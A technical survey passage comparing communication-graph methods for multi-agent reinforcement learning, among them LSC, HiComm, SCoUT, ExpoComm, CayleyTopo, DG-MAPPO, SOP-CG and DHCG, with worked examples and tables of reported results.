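In the battle game, LSC did much better with learned weights than with the same fixed weight for every agent, a comparison meant to check whether it matters who leads. But when all weights are equal, the tie-break decides the whole election, and the paper doesn't explain how it works. If the program followed the pseudocode literally, every agent would become a leader at the start, and the team would be fully connected. The fixed-weight version may therefore have done badly because it had too many leaders rather than the wrong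 ones.

### Why leaders might steady learning

Sheng and colleagues argue that agents struggle to pick out useful information when many messages arrive at once. In LSC, a follower usually reads one message instead of 63, which makes learning easier for its network. Leaders still have to interpret many messages, but fewer than a star's hub would. In the landmark game, LSC and the star both learned faster than the other two variants, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to leaders helping the team agree on global information. This result is about learning speed, and the averages over 50 test games do not show how much results would differ between training runs.

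Grouping also divides the load when the agents are spread out, since no leader has to handle everyone's messages. But the radius limits a leader's area but not how many followers it has. A circle with a radius of six cells covers more than 100 cells, so all 63 teammates could fit inside it. If a team gathers to surround an enemy, one leader could end up handling everyone's messages, as the hub does in a star network.

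The third benefit is that agents get global information in three rounds of communication. LSC's followers receive a global summary before every action, although it has passed through two leaders.

### What a summary loses

A leader has to fit many observations into one message. LSC's published settings list a message dimension of 3, so a leader with 20 followers would compress 20 reports into a few numbers. Because the leader adds the reports together, it also cannot always tell which follower sent which report.

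HiComm, a 2026 method by Runze Zhao and colleagues, sends pieces of the original observation instead of summaries. Its hierarchy is in the sender's observation, and it needs no groups of agents or leaders. In one test, six agents carry out a simulated cyberattack on a network with nine subnets. Each subnet has up to 16 computers, and each agent keeps five facts about every computer, such as whether the team has gained access to it.

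An agent that needs information first picks a subnet and then a teammate to ask. The teammate picks the computer in that subnet that best matches the request and sends back that computer's five facts unchanged. Making the three choices separately takes 9 + 5 + 16 = 30 scores, compared with 9 × 5 × 16 = 720 for making them all at once.

These choices are discrete, like LSC's election, but HiComm can still train through them using the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. This common technique samples a discrete choice in the forward pass and computes gradients from a smooth approximation of that choice. The gradients are inexact, but they let the communication module train together with the rest of the policy.

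Zhao and colleagues tested HiComm with two learning algorithms, MAPPO and IPPO. In IPPO, each agent's critic sees only that agent's own information. They also tested two versions of HiComm that send learned encodings. One encodes everything the sender knows about the network, and the other passes the five chosen facts through a small extra neural network.

| Reward in the cyberattack task | IPPO | MAPPO |
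|---|---|---|
| Every agent sees everything its teammates see | 1,763 | 2,110 |
| HiComm | 1,527 | 1,941 |
| HiComm, five facts re-encoded | 844 | 1,544 |
| HiComm, whole observation encoded | 961 | 1,109 |
| No messages | 1,436 | 990 |

With IPPO, both encoded versions did worse than sending no messages. This partly supports the concern about leaders. The re-encoded message still contains five numbers, so its size is unlikely to be the problem. Training the encoder together with the policy may be difficult. Learned encodings can work well, though. A simpler method that broadcasts compressed observations scored 1,603 with IPPO, more than HiComm, and LSC's summaries helped its agents survive.

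HiComm also beat two earlier communication methods in nine of ten comparisons across the cyberattack, StarCraft and football tasks, and sent up to 23 times less data. In the cyberattack task with MAPPO, each agent received 7.7 kilobytes per episode, compared with 8,421 kilobytes if agents shared everything they saw.

The hierarchy contributed to these results. When the teammate picked from all 144 computers at once instead of first receiving a subnet, the team's reward fell from 1,527 to 1,381 with IPPO, and from 1,941 to 690 with MAPPO, which is less than the team earned without messages.

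HiComm works well when an agent needs a specific piece of information. The agent hears about one computer from one teammate per step, so it would need many steps to learn how many computers its team controls. A leader that adds up its followers' reports could provide the total in a single exchange. Zhao and colleagues tested HiComm on teams of three to six agents and did not compare it with LSC, so it remains unclear how well HiComm would work with 64 agents.

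### Depending on a leader

Losing a leader's message can leave a follower with only its own view, while losing a follower's message deprives the team of one observation. If three leaders share 64 agents equally, losing one cuts off about a third of the team. When a leader dies in battle, its followers elect a new one at the next time step, because the election takes place before messages are sent. A leader that gives poor summaries is harder to replace, since the election depends only on weights, positions and who led before. Sheng and colleagues did not test lost messages or faulty leaders, and they leave bandwidth limits and delays to future work.

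*HHC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Hierarchical Hypergraph Communication, which groups agents without electing leaders and lets them belong to several groups at once. A hypergraph is a graph whose links can join any number of points, so one link can represent a whole group. A warehouse robot could be in one group with the robots helping it lift a box and in another with those sharing its corridor. In LSC, an agent belongs to two groups only if it happens to be near two leaders.

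In HHC, agents first exchange detailed information within their groups. Each group then becomes a virtual point in a second hypergraph, where the groups combine their information into a shared strategy. Liang and colleagues report that this works well in complex coordination tasks. *HYGMA* (Liu and Li, 2025) also uses hypergraphs, and clusters agents into groups by their state histories.

A virtual point cannot be destroyed in battle, but a machine must still do its calculations, as with the abstract managers of Marzi and colleagues. If one agent does them, the team depends on that agent much as it would on a leader. If every agent does them, each must receive the whole group's messages.

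### Keeping groups for longer

LSC's groups can change at every time step. Leaders tend to keep their role, but followers move in and out of range. An agent that switches leaders receives a summary of different teammates, and its network has to learn to handle the change.

*SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) keeps groups for ten time steps and has no leaders. At each step, an agent decides whether to send a message and picks one teammate to receive it, so a team of 100 sends at most 100 messages per step. Each message arrives one time step later, so agents don't wait for it.

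During training, SCoUT gives each agent partial membership in every group. Suppose agent 1 belongs 80% to group A and 20% to group B, agent 2 belongs 70% and 30%, and agent 3 belongs 10% and 90%. SCoUT measures how closely two agents are grouped by multiplying their shares in each group and adding the results. This gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 for agents 1 and 2, and 0.26 for agents 1 and 3. SCoUT uses these numbers to adjust the odds that an agent writes to each teammate. If nothing else favors either teammate, agent 1 writes to agent 2 about 70% of the time when choosing between agents 2 and 3. Because the shares change smoothly, SCoUT avoids the problem with LSC's election and can train the groups with gradients.

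SCoUT's critic predicts one value for each group, so a team of 100 agents in ten groups needs ten predictions. After training, the agents no longer use the critic or the groups and rely on what they have learned about whom to message.

SCoUT also estimates how useful each message was. It predicts the receiver's future reward with all the messages it received, then again with one message removed, and credits the sender with the difference. This can miss the value of messages that overlap. If two agents report the same enemy, removing either report changes the prediction little, so neither sender gets much credit, even though the receiver needed at least one report. Vora and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture such interactions.

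Vora and colleagues tested SCoUT in a version of the battle game with 20 to 100 agents on each side. It won all 20 test games at every size. Li and colleagues' sparse-graph method won none with 20 agents per side and 95 to 96% with 64 or more. It also took 59 to 101 steps to eliminate half the enemies, compared with 24 to 31 for SCoUT. CommFormer never won, but the researchers stopped its training early on the two largest sizes because it was too slow. SCoUT's win rates are not comparable with LSC's kill-to-death ratio because both sides had the same strength in this version and the researchers did not test LSC.

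They also tested the parts of SCoUT separately in a pursuit game, in which agents catch randomly moving targets by surrounding them. The table shows the average share of targets caught in 20 test games.

| Pursuers | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 94% | 93% | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Without groups | 57% | 10% | 14% | 37% | 41% |
| Without credit for single messages | 72% | 18% | 28% | 29% | 58% |
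| Li and colleagues | 86% | 58% | 62% | 72% | 69% |

Removing the groups reduced SCoUT's performance the most at four of the five sizes, but it also removed the critic that depends on them. The test therefore cannot separate the benefit of grouping messages from that of having fewer values to learn. Both reduced versions did worse than the method of Li and colleagues, which suggests that SCoUT needs all its parts to work well.

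The groups influenced whom agents wrote to, but most messages went to other groups. With 100 agents on each side of the battle game, 41% of messages went to members of the sender's own group, compared with the 10% expected if agents had chosen recipients at random. Across all sizes of both games, the share was between 24% and 49%.

Vora and colleagues trained SCoUT with 4, 6, 8 or 12 groups that lasted 5, 10, 15 or 20 steps. Eight groups lasting ten steps gave the best results in both the battle game with 64 agents and the pursuit game with 40. Four groups did worst at every duration in the battle game, while several other combinations came close to the best in the pursuit game. They suggest that agents cannot settle into groups that change too often, and that groups that last too long no longer fit the situation. They did not test groups that change at every step, as LSC's can, so their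 results do not show how much those changes harm LSC's performance.

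## Sparse graphs with loops that also scale

A team with leaders sends few messages, but it has to elect the leaders or learn the groups, and each leader handles more traffic than its followers. Another option is to give every agent the same small number of links, chosen by a fixed rule that keeps any two agents within a few hops of each other. This graph has loops, so it is neither a DAG nor a hierarchy. Li and colleagues built such a method, ExpoComm, and tested it with up to 100 agents.

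### Links that double in length

ExpoComm numbers the agents from 0 to N − 1 in random order, as if they sat in a circle. In its exponential graph, each agent sends messages to the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places further round, as long as the distance is less than N. With 64 agents the distances are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each agent therefore has six outgoing links, and the team sends 64 × 6 = 384 messages per round. (The formula Li and colleagues give for the number of links leaves out one distance and would make it 320.)

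A message from agent 0 reaches agent 13 in three hops, because 13 = 8 + 4 + 1. Every distance up to 63 is a sum of at most six different powers of two, so a message reaches any agent in at most six hops. It reaches 6 teammates after one round, 21 after two, 41 after three and all 63 after six. Each agent sends and receives a total of 12 messages per round, compared with 28 for the leader of a group of eight.

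The graph has many loops. Agents 0 and 32 message each other, and the links of length 1 form a ring around the whole team.

In the one-peer version, each agent sends only one message per time step. All agents send to the teammate 1 place away at the first step, 2 places away at the second, then 4, 8, 16 and 32, and then they start again. The number of agents that have a piece of news doubles at each step, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. On its way to agent 13, the news from agent 0 moves at the steps for 1, 4 and 8 and waits during the step for 2. Spreading everyone's news takes 6 × 64 = 384 messages, as many as the static graph uses in a single round. (The formula printed for this version restarts the cycle one step early, so with 64 agents the jump of 32 would never occur. The accompanying text includes it.)

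### Messages that carry a memory

In ExpoComm, agents exchange one round of messages per time step, so information travels only one hop in that time. At each step, an agent combines its own previous message with those it has just received. It sends the result on and uses it, together with its own history, to choose an action. It can act while it sends, so no agent waits for another. However, with 64 agents, information from the most distant teammate is six steps old when it arrives.

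In the one-peer version, an agent hears from only one teammate at a time, so it must also remember what it heard earlier. Li and colleagues use a recurrent network that updates a fixed-size memory with each new message. In the static version, an attention network merges the incoming messages.

The team's reward gives little guidance about what such a message should contain, so Li and colleagues add a second training objective, in one of two forms. If the full state is available and compact, a small extra network, discarded after training, predicts it from each agent's message, and the prediction error is used to train the message.

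The second objective uses contrastive learning. The algorithm takes one agent's message and adjusts the messages so that it resembles a teammate's message from the same time step more than 20 messages from times too distant to carry the same information. Agents thus learn to send what identifies the team's current situation instead of details that only one of them knows. Performance fell when Li and colleagues removed either the memory or this objective. They report that removing the memory hurt most in tasks where events are strongly linked over time, and that messages trained without the contrastive objective could even make decisions worse.

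### Tests with 20 to 100 agents

Li and colleagues ran twelve scenarios with five seeds each. Six were grid games, in which 20 to 64 agents fought a battle or 25 to 61 agents tried to tag fleeing opponents. In the other six, 50 or 100 agents each maintained one component of an engineering system, choosing whether to inspect it, repair it or leave it alone. Failures and repairs both cost money, so the agents had to balance the two.

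The ExpoComm paper compares ExpoComm with the same algorithm without messages, with links to the nearest teammates, with CommFormer (which learns its links) and with random graphs. Each method had a budget of either one link or about log₂ N links per agent, where N is the number of agents. In the grid games, ExpoComm's one-peer version did best in most scenarios, although it sent the fewest messages. CommNet did about as well in the tagging game.

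For the engineering tasks, the table shows the percentage improvement over an expert-designed rule, so 0 means equal to the rule.

| | No messages | CommNet | Random graph, 1 link | Exponential, 1 link | Exponential, 6–7 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent wear, 50 agents | 26.4 | 26.1 | 24.9 | 27.3 | 28.3 |
| Related wear, 50 agents | 24.8 | 26.1 | 34.6 | 43.8 | 40.0 |
| Wind farm, 50 agents | 62.5 | 53.7 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
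| Independent wear, 100 agents | 12.9 | −65.9 | 21.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Related wear, 100 agents | −40.2 | −82.8 | −65.1 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| Wind farm, 100 agents | 65.6 | 34.7 | 66.7 | 65.3 | 66.2 |

The exponential graph helped most when components wore out in related ways, so that agents could learn about their own components from another agent's inspection. It made hardly any difference on the wind farm, where teams without messages came within three points of it. With 100 agents and related wear, it also made results more consistent across runs, with a standard deviation over the five seeds of 24 for the one-peer version and 96 for the team without messages. A random graph with seven links per agent scored 9.8 in the same setting, so much of the benefit comes from having enough sparse links and only part from their exact pattern.

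The rule for choosing links depends only on the number of agents, so a team can grow without learning new links. To test this, Li and colleagues trained teams in the battle game, then enlarged them without further training and had each pair of methods play 200 games. ExpoComm and the random graph transferred well compared with the other methods, and ExpoComm was better when each agent had only one link. CommFormer could not take part because it learns a fixed set of links for one team size. The methods fought each other, so the result does not show how much worse an enlarged team performs than one trained at the larger size.

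Other researchers have found ExpoComm less dependable. Vora and colleagues, whose test of it appears in the previous section, also tried a variant with fixed recipients. It won no games with 64 agents per side and 65% with 100, far fewer in both cases than the variant with changing recipients. They suggest that fixed partners are too restrictive in a battle, where the teammates worth talking to keep changing. Neither variant won any games with 20 agents per side. Li and colleagues also ran battles with 20 agents, but with a reduced view and opponents trained in advance.

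In *RAVEN*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a single-recipient version of Li and colleagues' graph on small teams. It won 94.5% of games on the hard StarCraft map MMM2, compared with 57.8% for QMIX without messages. On Crypto, a task with an eavesdropper, it scored −31.2, below QMIX's 0.4 and the best method's 48. Crypto gives its agents different roles, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their graph ignores such differences.

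Link counts are also a poor measure of bandwidth. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, ExpoComm's messages took 2,048 or 4,096 bits, while their own method sends 2-bit messages. At 2,048 bits per message, one step of the one-peer graph with 64 agents would take about 131,000 bits, while a fully connected team of 64 sending 2-bit messages would need about 8,000.

### Searching for better jumps

*Cayley Graph Optimization for Scalable Multi-Agent Communication Topologies* (Luo and Shao, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose the jumps instead of fixing them at powers of two. Its links work both ways, and its graphs are circulant Cayley graphs, meaning that every agent uses the same jumps around the circle. The program picks the jumps one at a time. Its reward is higher when the finished graph has a smaller diameter, and it gets extra reward along the way for jumps likely to spread information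 evenly.

CayleyTopo was compared in simulation with other graphs of 1,024 agents. Each graph had seven jumps, so each agent had 14 neighbors. Each transmission succeeded with probability 0.75.

| | CayleyTopo | ExpoComm's jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds until 90% of agents are informed | 17.8 | 33.3 |
| Rounds until all are informed | 24.5 | 42.0 |
| Total transmissions | about 10,500 | about 20,200 |
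| Largest connected part after losing 85% of links | 84.3% | 83.1% |

When 30% to 70% of links failed, information reached 90% of agents about 40% sooner with CayleyTopo than with ExpoComm's graph. With 85% of links gone, the two graphs stayed about equally well connected, and a large random network with 14 links per agent would also keep about 84% of its agents connected. When failures depended on distance, CayleyTopo always kept at least 80% of agents connected, while ExpoComm's graph never did.

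The comparison puts ExpoComm at a disadvantage. A full exponential graph of 1,024 agents has ten jumps, from 1 to 512, and the limit of seven apparently removed the three longest. An agent 512 places away would then be at least eight hops away instead of one. The speeds are also hard to interpret. If every informed agent wrote to all its neighbors, as the paper describes, 1,024 agents would send 14,336 messages in one round, more than CayleyTopo used in a whole run. The fully connected network did not finish within 120 rounds, although it should need only a few. The simulation must therefore limit sending in a way the paper does not explain.

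Luo and Shao trained only the program that picks the jumps, not a team of agents, so it remains open whether agents on these graphs would make better decisions. There is also a limit to how much better jumps can shorten the paths between agents. Jumping 5 places and then 9 leads to the same agent as jumping 9 and then 5, so with seven two-way jumps at most 575 agents lie within three hops of any agent. Some pairs among 1,024 agents must therefore be at least four hops apart, one more than the general bound that Luo and Shao use for comparison.

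### Why these loops do less harm

A loop can distort max-sum because its messages carry preferences about decisions that nobody has made yet, so an agent has no fact against which to check a preference that comes back to it. ExpoComm's messages are about what agents have seen. An observation that returns to its sender around a loop is old but still agrees with what the sender saw. The agents also don't need the messages to converge, since they act at every step on whatever they have received so far.

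With suitable arithmetic, loops need not distort the information at all. Exponential graphs come from distributed training, where many computers average their copies of a neural network. Ying, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training*, proved that the one-peer graph computes the exact average in log₂ n steps if the number of computers n is a power of two. Suppose four agents hold the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and each repeatedly averages its number with the one it receives:

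| | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| After the jump of 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| After the jump of 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every agent ends with the true average because each number reaches it by exactly one route within the two steps. With six agents and jumps of 1, 2 and 4, eight routes lead to each agent but there are only six numbers, so each agent double-counts its own number and that of the agent one place before it. Repeating the cycle shrinks the error.

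Agents on the static graph approach the average but never reach it exactly. For 64 agents, Ying and colleagues' bound guarantees only that disagreement shrinks to 5/7 of its previous size each round, so up to 13% can remain after six rounds. The one-peer graph removes all disagreement in six rounds, with a sixth of the messages.

Loops do cause trouble when agents add up evidence without tracking its source. Engineers who combine sensor readings from many robots call this double counting or rumor propagation. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) describes how data an agent has sent out circulates back to it. The usual remedy, covariance intersection, takes a weighted average of the estimates, which is safe but often understates their certainty. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations*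 (2019) warns that agents connected by several paths become confident in wrong beliefs unless they track what they already share, and that exact tracking is demanding on general graphs.

Averaging is another way to count every reading only once. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, explains that if neighbors on a connected graph repeatedly average their new evidence with well-chosen weights, every agent's value approaches the team's average. Each agent then multiplies that value by the number of agents to recover the total.

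ExpoComm's recurrent network does not average, so these guarantees do not apply to it. Its second training objective should discourage double counting, at least when the network is trained to predict the true state, because an agent that counts one enemy twice predicts the state badly.

### No view of current actions

ExpoComm's speed depends on agents not waiting for one another, so an agent cannot respond to a choice a teammate is making at the same step. If two predators beside a prey are both undecided, one may therefore still try to catch it alone. An agent could in principle announce a plan for the next step, but ExpoComm's second objective trains messages to describe the situation instead.

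A shared rule such as "both catch when both are in place" needs no announcement, but it works only if the agents have the same information at the same time. When agent 0 sees a prey escape, agent 1 learns of it one step later and agent 63 up to six steps later. In the meantime, a rule that depends on the prey's position may send them in different directions. The contrastive objective reduces such differences by making messages from the same step alike, but it cannot make information reach agents sooner.

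### Learning with local links only

The exponential graph does not account for where agents are. Agents 0 and 1 are linked but may be at opposite ends of a map, so every agent needs a channel that reaches the whole team. Ying and colleagues study only data centers, where engineers control the network, and exclude wireless networks whose links engineers cannot freely change. Robots in rough terrain may be able to reach only nearby teammates.

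*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning under Constrained Communications* (Shaik, Wang and Smereka, 2026) introduces DG-MAPPO, a method that uses local links during training as well as execution, so it needs no central critic. Before each action, agents exchange messages with their neighbors for a set number of rounds and use an attention network to weigh what they receive. Each agent trains its own policy and critic on the information it receives. Neighbors also average the weights of their attention networks after each update, and an extra loss pulls their summaries of the situation closer together. The method assumes that a path connects every pair of agents and that all agents receive the same reward or can compute the average of their individual rewards.

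With a communication range of 9 units in StarCraft, DG-MAPPO won 98.9% of games on MMM2, against 91.2% for the best of three methods with centralized training. With 25 agents it won 95.3%, against 100% for MAPPO. Shaik and colleagues took the other methods' StarCraft results from earlier papers. Agents trained with those methods don't exchange messages when they act, so DG-MAPPO's lead on MMM2 may come more from the extra information its agents receive than from decentralized training.

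They then cut the range to 4 units and varied the number of rounds per step:

| Win rate, range of 4 units | 1 round | Half as many rounds as agents | As many rounds as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z (6 agents) | 77.1% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| MMM2 (10 agents) | 90.6% | 92.7% | 93.1% |

Most of the benefit came from the first few rounds of communication. In a simulated running robot with six joints, where each joint could communicate only with the joints next to it, three rounds roughly matched centralized training and six did better.

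In the averaging step, each agent gives equal weight to itself and all its neighbors, so agents with more neighbors have more influence on the result, a flaw that exponential graphs avoid. For example, if agent A links to B and C, which do not link to each other, repeated averaging gives A a weight of 3/7 and the other two 2/7 each.

Local links also spread information more slowly as the team grows. If 64 agents on an 8×8 grid talk only to their immediate neighbors, they send 224 messages per round, fewer than the exponential graph's 384, but information takes up to 14 rounds to cross the grid instead of six. On a 32×32 grid of 1,024 agents it takes up to 62 rounds, compared with ten in the full exponential graph. If agents wait for all these rounds before acting, local links use more messages in total. They can still save energy, because the power needed for a transmission grows with at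 least the square of the distance. Sending one message across ten units of distance takes about 100 times the energy of sending it across one, while ten short hops take ten times. Shaik and colleagues tested no team larger than 25, so their results do not show how the longer delays affect learning.

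## Choosing the communication graph as an action

ExpoComm's links depend only on the number of agents, and DG-MAPPO's depend on the agents' positions. A team can also learn which links suit the situation by treating the choice of graph as an action. LSC does this to a limited extent, as its agents learn how strongly to bid for leadership. In other methods, the team chooses the links directly.

A team can learn to choose a communication graph in the same way it learns to choose moves. It isn't told which graph is right, so it tries one, acts on it, collects the reward and updates its estimate of that graph's value in that situation. Graphs are harder to choose than moves because there are so many of them. Ten agents can form 945 different pairings, 100 million trees and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ DAGs, so no network can output a separate value for every possible graph. A graph also affects the reward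 only indirectly, through the agents' actions.

### A coordinator that picks pairs or trees

SOP-CG, the method with which Yang and colleagues avoid loops in coordination graphs, adds an imaginary coordinator to the team. The coordinator's only action is to pick a graph G from an allowed set. The value of a joint action then depends on the graph:

Q(τ, a; G) = Σᵢ qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ) + Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ qᵢⱼ(τᵢ, τⱼ, aᵢ, aⱼ)

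Here τ stands for the histories of all agents, and the second sum covers only the links in G. At each time step the team takes the joint action and the graph that together give the highest value:

(a*, G*) = arg max over a and G of Q(τ, a; G)

The coordinator is only a way of describing this search, which the agents can carry out by exchanging messages.

Yang and colleagues tested two sets of graphs, pairings and trees. In a pairing, each agent has one partner, except that one agent is left alone when the number of agents is odd. In a tree, n − 1 links connect all n agents. Neither has loops in its skeleton, so the agents can always find the best joint action on the graph they have chosen.

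In the three-robot triangle, two of the pairs earn 3 for taking different corridors, the third pair earns 2, and the team earns 1 if robot 1 goes left. A tree over three robots has two links, so the coordinator must drop one. The best total is 7 on the tree that keeps both links worth 3, and 6 on each of the other two trees. The coordinator drops the link worth 2, and the team plays left, right, left, which is also the best joint action on the full triangle.

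To choose a pairing, the agents first work out the highest value each possible pair could achieve. They then find the pairing with the highest total exactly, using an algorithm Jack Edmonds published in 1965. Trees are harder, because each new link can change the best actions of all the agents it connects. Yang and colleagues use a greedy rule, which can miss the best tree. It starts with no links and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the value of the best joint action without closing a loop.

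The table shows how computation grows with the number of agents n, actions A and max-sum rounds k. The last column gives estimates for 20 agents, nine actions and ten rounds, ignoring constant factors.

| | Choosing the graph | Choosing the actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | n³, exact | nA², exact | 9,620 |
| Tree | n³A², greedy | nA², exact | 649,620 |
| Complete graph | none | kn²A², approximate | 324,000 |

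These are worst cases, and Yang and colleagues skip many of the steps for trees. On a pursuit task with 20 agents and nine actions, a million training steps took 6 hours with pairings, 8 with trees and 8.5 with the complete graph of Böhmer and colleagues, including two hours for the simulator in each case.

### Learning what a graph is worth

SOP-CG learns the value of a graph with the same Q-learning rule as the value of a move. After each step, the team stores its joint action, the graph and the reward r. It later adjusts Q(τ, a; G) toward the target

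y = r + γ · max over a′ and G′ of Q(τ′, a′; G′),

where τ′ contains the histories one step later, and an older copy of the network supplies the values on the right.

The graph G does not appear in the target because the reward and the next state depend only on the joint action, so an exact value function would give a joint action the same value under every graph. The choice of graph matters only because a graph with few links cannot express every interaction, and some graphs therefore describe the situation better than others.

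If the coordinator picks the graph with the highest value, a graph could score well by leaving out a penalty. Suppose two predators in a larger team stand beside a prey, and the link between them carries 10 for a joint catch and −5 for a lone one. The coordinator can hide the penalty for a lone catch by linking both predators to other teammates. The network can avoid this by giving each predator a utility of −5 for catching and giving the link a bonus of 20 when both catch. A lone catch then earns −5 under every graph, and a joint catch earns −5 − 5 + 20 = 10 if the graph includes the link.

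The maximum over graphs also makes the targets too high. Suppose three graphs all have a true value of 5, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The highest estimate is 6 unless all three are too low, which happens one time in eight, so the maximum averages 5.75. With γ = 0.99, the target is about 0.74 too high, and the error spreads to the values of earlier states. Ordinary Q-learning already overestimates because of its maximum over actions, and SOP-CG adds a second maximum.

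Yang and colleagues reduce this error with graph relabeling. Instead of updating the value under the stored graph, they update it under whichever graph currently gives the stored joint action its highest value:

loss = (y − max over G of Q(τ, a; G))²

Suppose the target is 6, and the estimate is 6 under the stored graph but 9 under another. The original loss is zero, so the 9 remains and can inflate later targets. With relabeling, the loss is (6 − 9)² = 9, and training lowers the inflated estimate. This pushes the value under every graph to the target or below. The extra search is easy because the actions are already fixed, so finding the best tree is a standard maximum spanning tree problem. Relabeling does not remove the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum over actions.

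Yang and colleagues tested relabeling by training SOP-CG with and without it on the pursuit task and on a game in which ten agents chase three faster opponents. Without relabeling, the team was more likely to get stuck with a poor strategy, and its performance on the pursuit task sometimes collapsed. Relabeling therefore improved both run-to-run stability and the average result.

When Yang and colleagues replaced the greedy tree search with an exhaustive search on Aloha, training was steadier, but peak performance was about the same.

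The SOP-CG paper acknowledges that it has no strong convergence guarantee for either the graphs or the value functions. Exact search on a tree makes SOP-CG's message passing stable, but the evidence that its learning is stable is experimental.

### Letting attention propose the graph

DHCG, the method of Liu and colleagues, chooses among directed graphs, so it needs another way to avoid loops. Each agent first makes a provisional decision from its own history and encodes both into a query and a key. DHCG compares the query with every agent's key, as in TarMAC. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, where Gᵢⱼ is how strongly agent i attends to agent j. DHCG sets each agent's weight on itself, and any weight below a fixed threshold δ, to zero.

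The team then treats the matrix G as a continuous action. A critic estimates the return from state s if the team uses G, and training adjusts the attention network to raise this estimate. Unlike SOP-CG's value function, the critic takes only the state and the graph as input, not the joint action, so its estimate depends on how the agents currently act when they use that graph.

Plain attention tends to produce loops. If each of n agents must attend to at least one other, a path that follows these links from any agent returns to an agent it has already visited after at most n steps. With four agents, the path might run 1, 3, 2, 4, and agent 4 must then attend to one of the other three. A DAG therefore needs at least one agent that attends to no other.

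Softmax makes this difficult because it never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every agent attends at least slightly to every other before the threshold is applied. In an eight-agent team, if an agent's weights on the other seven add up to 1, the largest is at least 1/7, and a threshold below 1/7 cannot cut the agent off from all of them. It can be cut off if the softmax also covers the agent itself, because the agent can put most of its weight on itself. DHCG then sets that weight to zero, and the remaining weights can all fall below the threshold. Liu and colleagues report that attention without constraints pushes agents toward full connection and fails to learn acyclic graphs.

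### Measuring loops with a smooth penalty

DHCG discourages loops by subtracting a penalty from the critic's reward. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, devised the penalty for a different problem, which is finding a DAG that explains statistical data. A yes-or-no test for loops gives a learning algorithm no gradient to follow. They replaced it with a smooth function that is zero exactly when the graph has no loops:

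h(G) = tr(exp(G∘G)) − n

The term G∘G squares every weight, which keeps positive and negative weights from canceling out. If we call the result B, the matrix exponential is I + B + B²/2! + B³/3! + …, where I is the identity matrix. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal. Just as powers of an adjacency matrix count paths, the diagonal of Bᵐ counts the m-link routes that return to their start, weighted by the strength of their links. A graph without loops has no such routes, so only I contributes to the trace. Its trace is n, and subtracting n leaves 0.

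For two agents linked both ways with weight 1, every even power of B is the identity matrix and every odd power has zeros on its diagonal. The penalty is therefore 2/2! + 2/4! + 2/6! + …, or about 1.09. If only one link exists, B² is zero and so is the penalty.

Liu and colleagues print the formula with an extra identity matrix inside the trace. This adds n to every graph's penalty, so it does not change how graphs rank by penalty.

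The size of the penalty does not always match how much a loop matters:

| Graph | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One-way link, any weight | 0 |
| Two agents linked both ways, weight 1 | 1.09 |
| Two agents linked both ways, weight 0.5 | 0.06 |
| One-way ring of three agents, weight 1 | 0.50 |
| One-way ring of eight agents, weight 1 | 0.0002 |
| Eight agents, all linked both ways, weight 1/7 | 0.012 |

Dividing by factorials keeps the numbers manageable, but it makes the penalty for long loops tiny. A ring of eight agents, each waiting for the next, is as deadlocked as a pair, but its penalty is over 5,000 times smaller. The last row is the graph that attention produces when every agent spreads its weight evenly. Its penalty is small even though it contains every possible loop, so the team can reduce the penalty by spreading attention thinly instead of settling on an order.

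Squaring also reduces the penalty on loops with small weights. Attention weights are never negative, so the formula would still work without squaring, and the penalty for the loop with weights of 0.5 would be 0.26 instead of 0.06. *Concomitant DAG Learning* (2026) recommends dropping the squares for nonnegative weights in a newer penalty based on the logarithm of a determinant. It also describes a version that replaces the exponential with a polynomial and takes less computation.

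This kind of penalty also weakens as the graph gets closer to having no loops. Its gradient for each link is proportional to the link's weight and to the strength of the routes leading back from the receiver to the sender. In a graph without loops, one of the two is always zero, so the gradient vanishes, as *On the Convergence of Continuous Constrained Optimization for Structure Learning* (2020) proves. *DAGs with No Fears* (2020) shows that the usual methods for justifying the standard optimality conditions fail for such constraints.

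Suppose agent 1 attends to agent 2 with weight 1, and agent 2 attends back with a small weight b. The penalty is then about b². If the return link adds 0.2b to the team's expected return and the penalty has a multiplier of 1, the best weight is b = 0.1. A larger fixed multiplier would weaken the loop but never remove it.

Zheng and colleagues deal with this by raising the multiplier until the penalty falls below a small tolerance, then deleting all weak links. DHCG keeps its multiplier fixed and relies on the threshold δ and a second step.

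### Projecting onto a graph without loops

In the second step, DHCG looks for a nearby graph that cannot contain loops. It borrows a construction called No-Curl, which *Scalable Variational Causal Discovery Unconstrained by Acyclicity* (2024) describes as a simple way to turn any weighted directed graph into a DAG. Every agent i gets a score pᵢ, and the new weight of the link i → j is

Wᵢⱼ × max(0, pⱼ − pᵢ)

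A link survives only if it leads to a higher score. A path can therefore only climb, so it can't return to its start.

In DHCG, an agent's score is, up to a constant factor, the number of agents that can reach it along the links of the proposed graph minus the number it can reach. Take four agents with the links 1 → 2, 2 → 3, 3 → 2 and 3 → 4. Agent 1 reaches three agents and no agent reaches it, so it scores −3. Agent 4 scores 3. Agents 2 and 3 each reach two agents and are reached by two, so both score 0. The projection keeps the links 1 → 2 and 3 → 4 but removes both links between agents 2 and 3.

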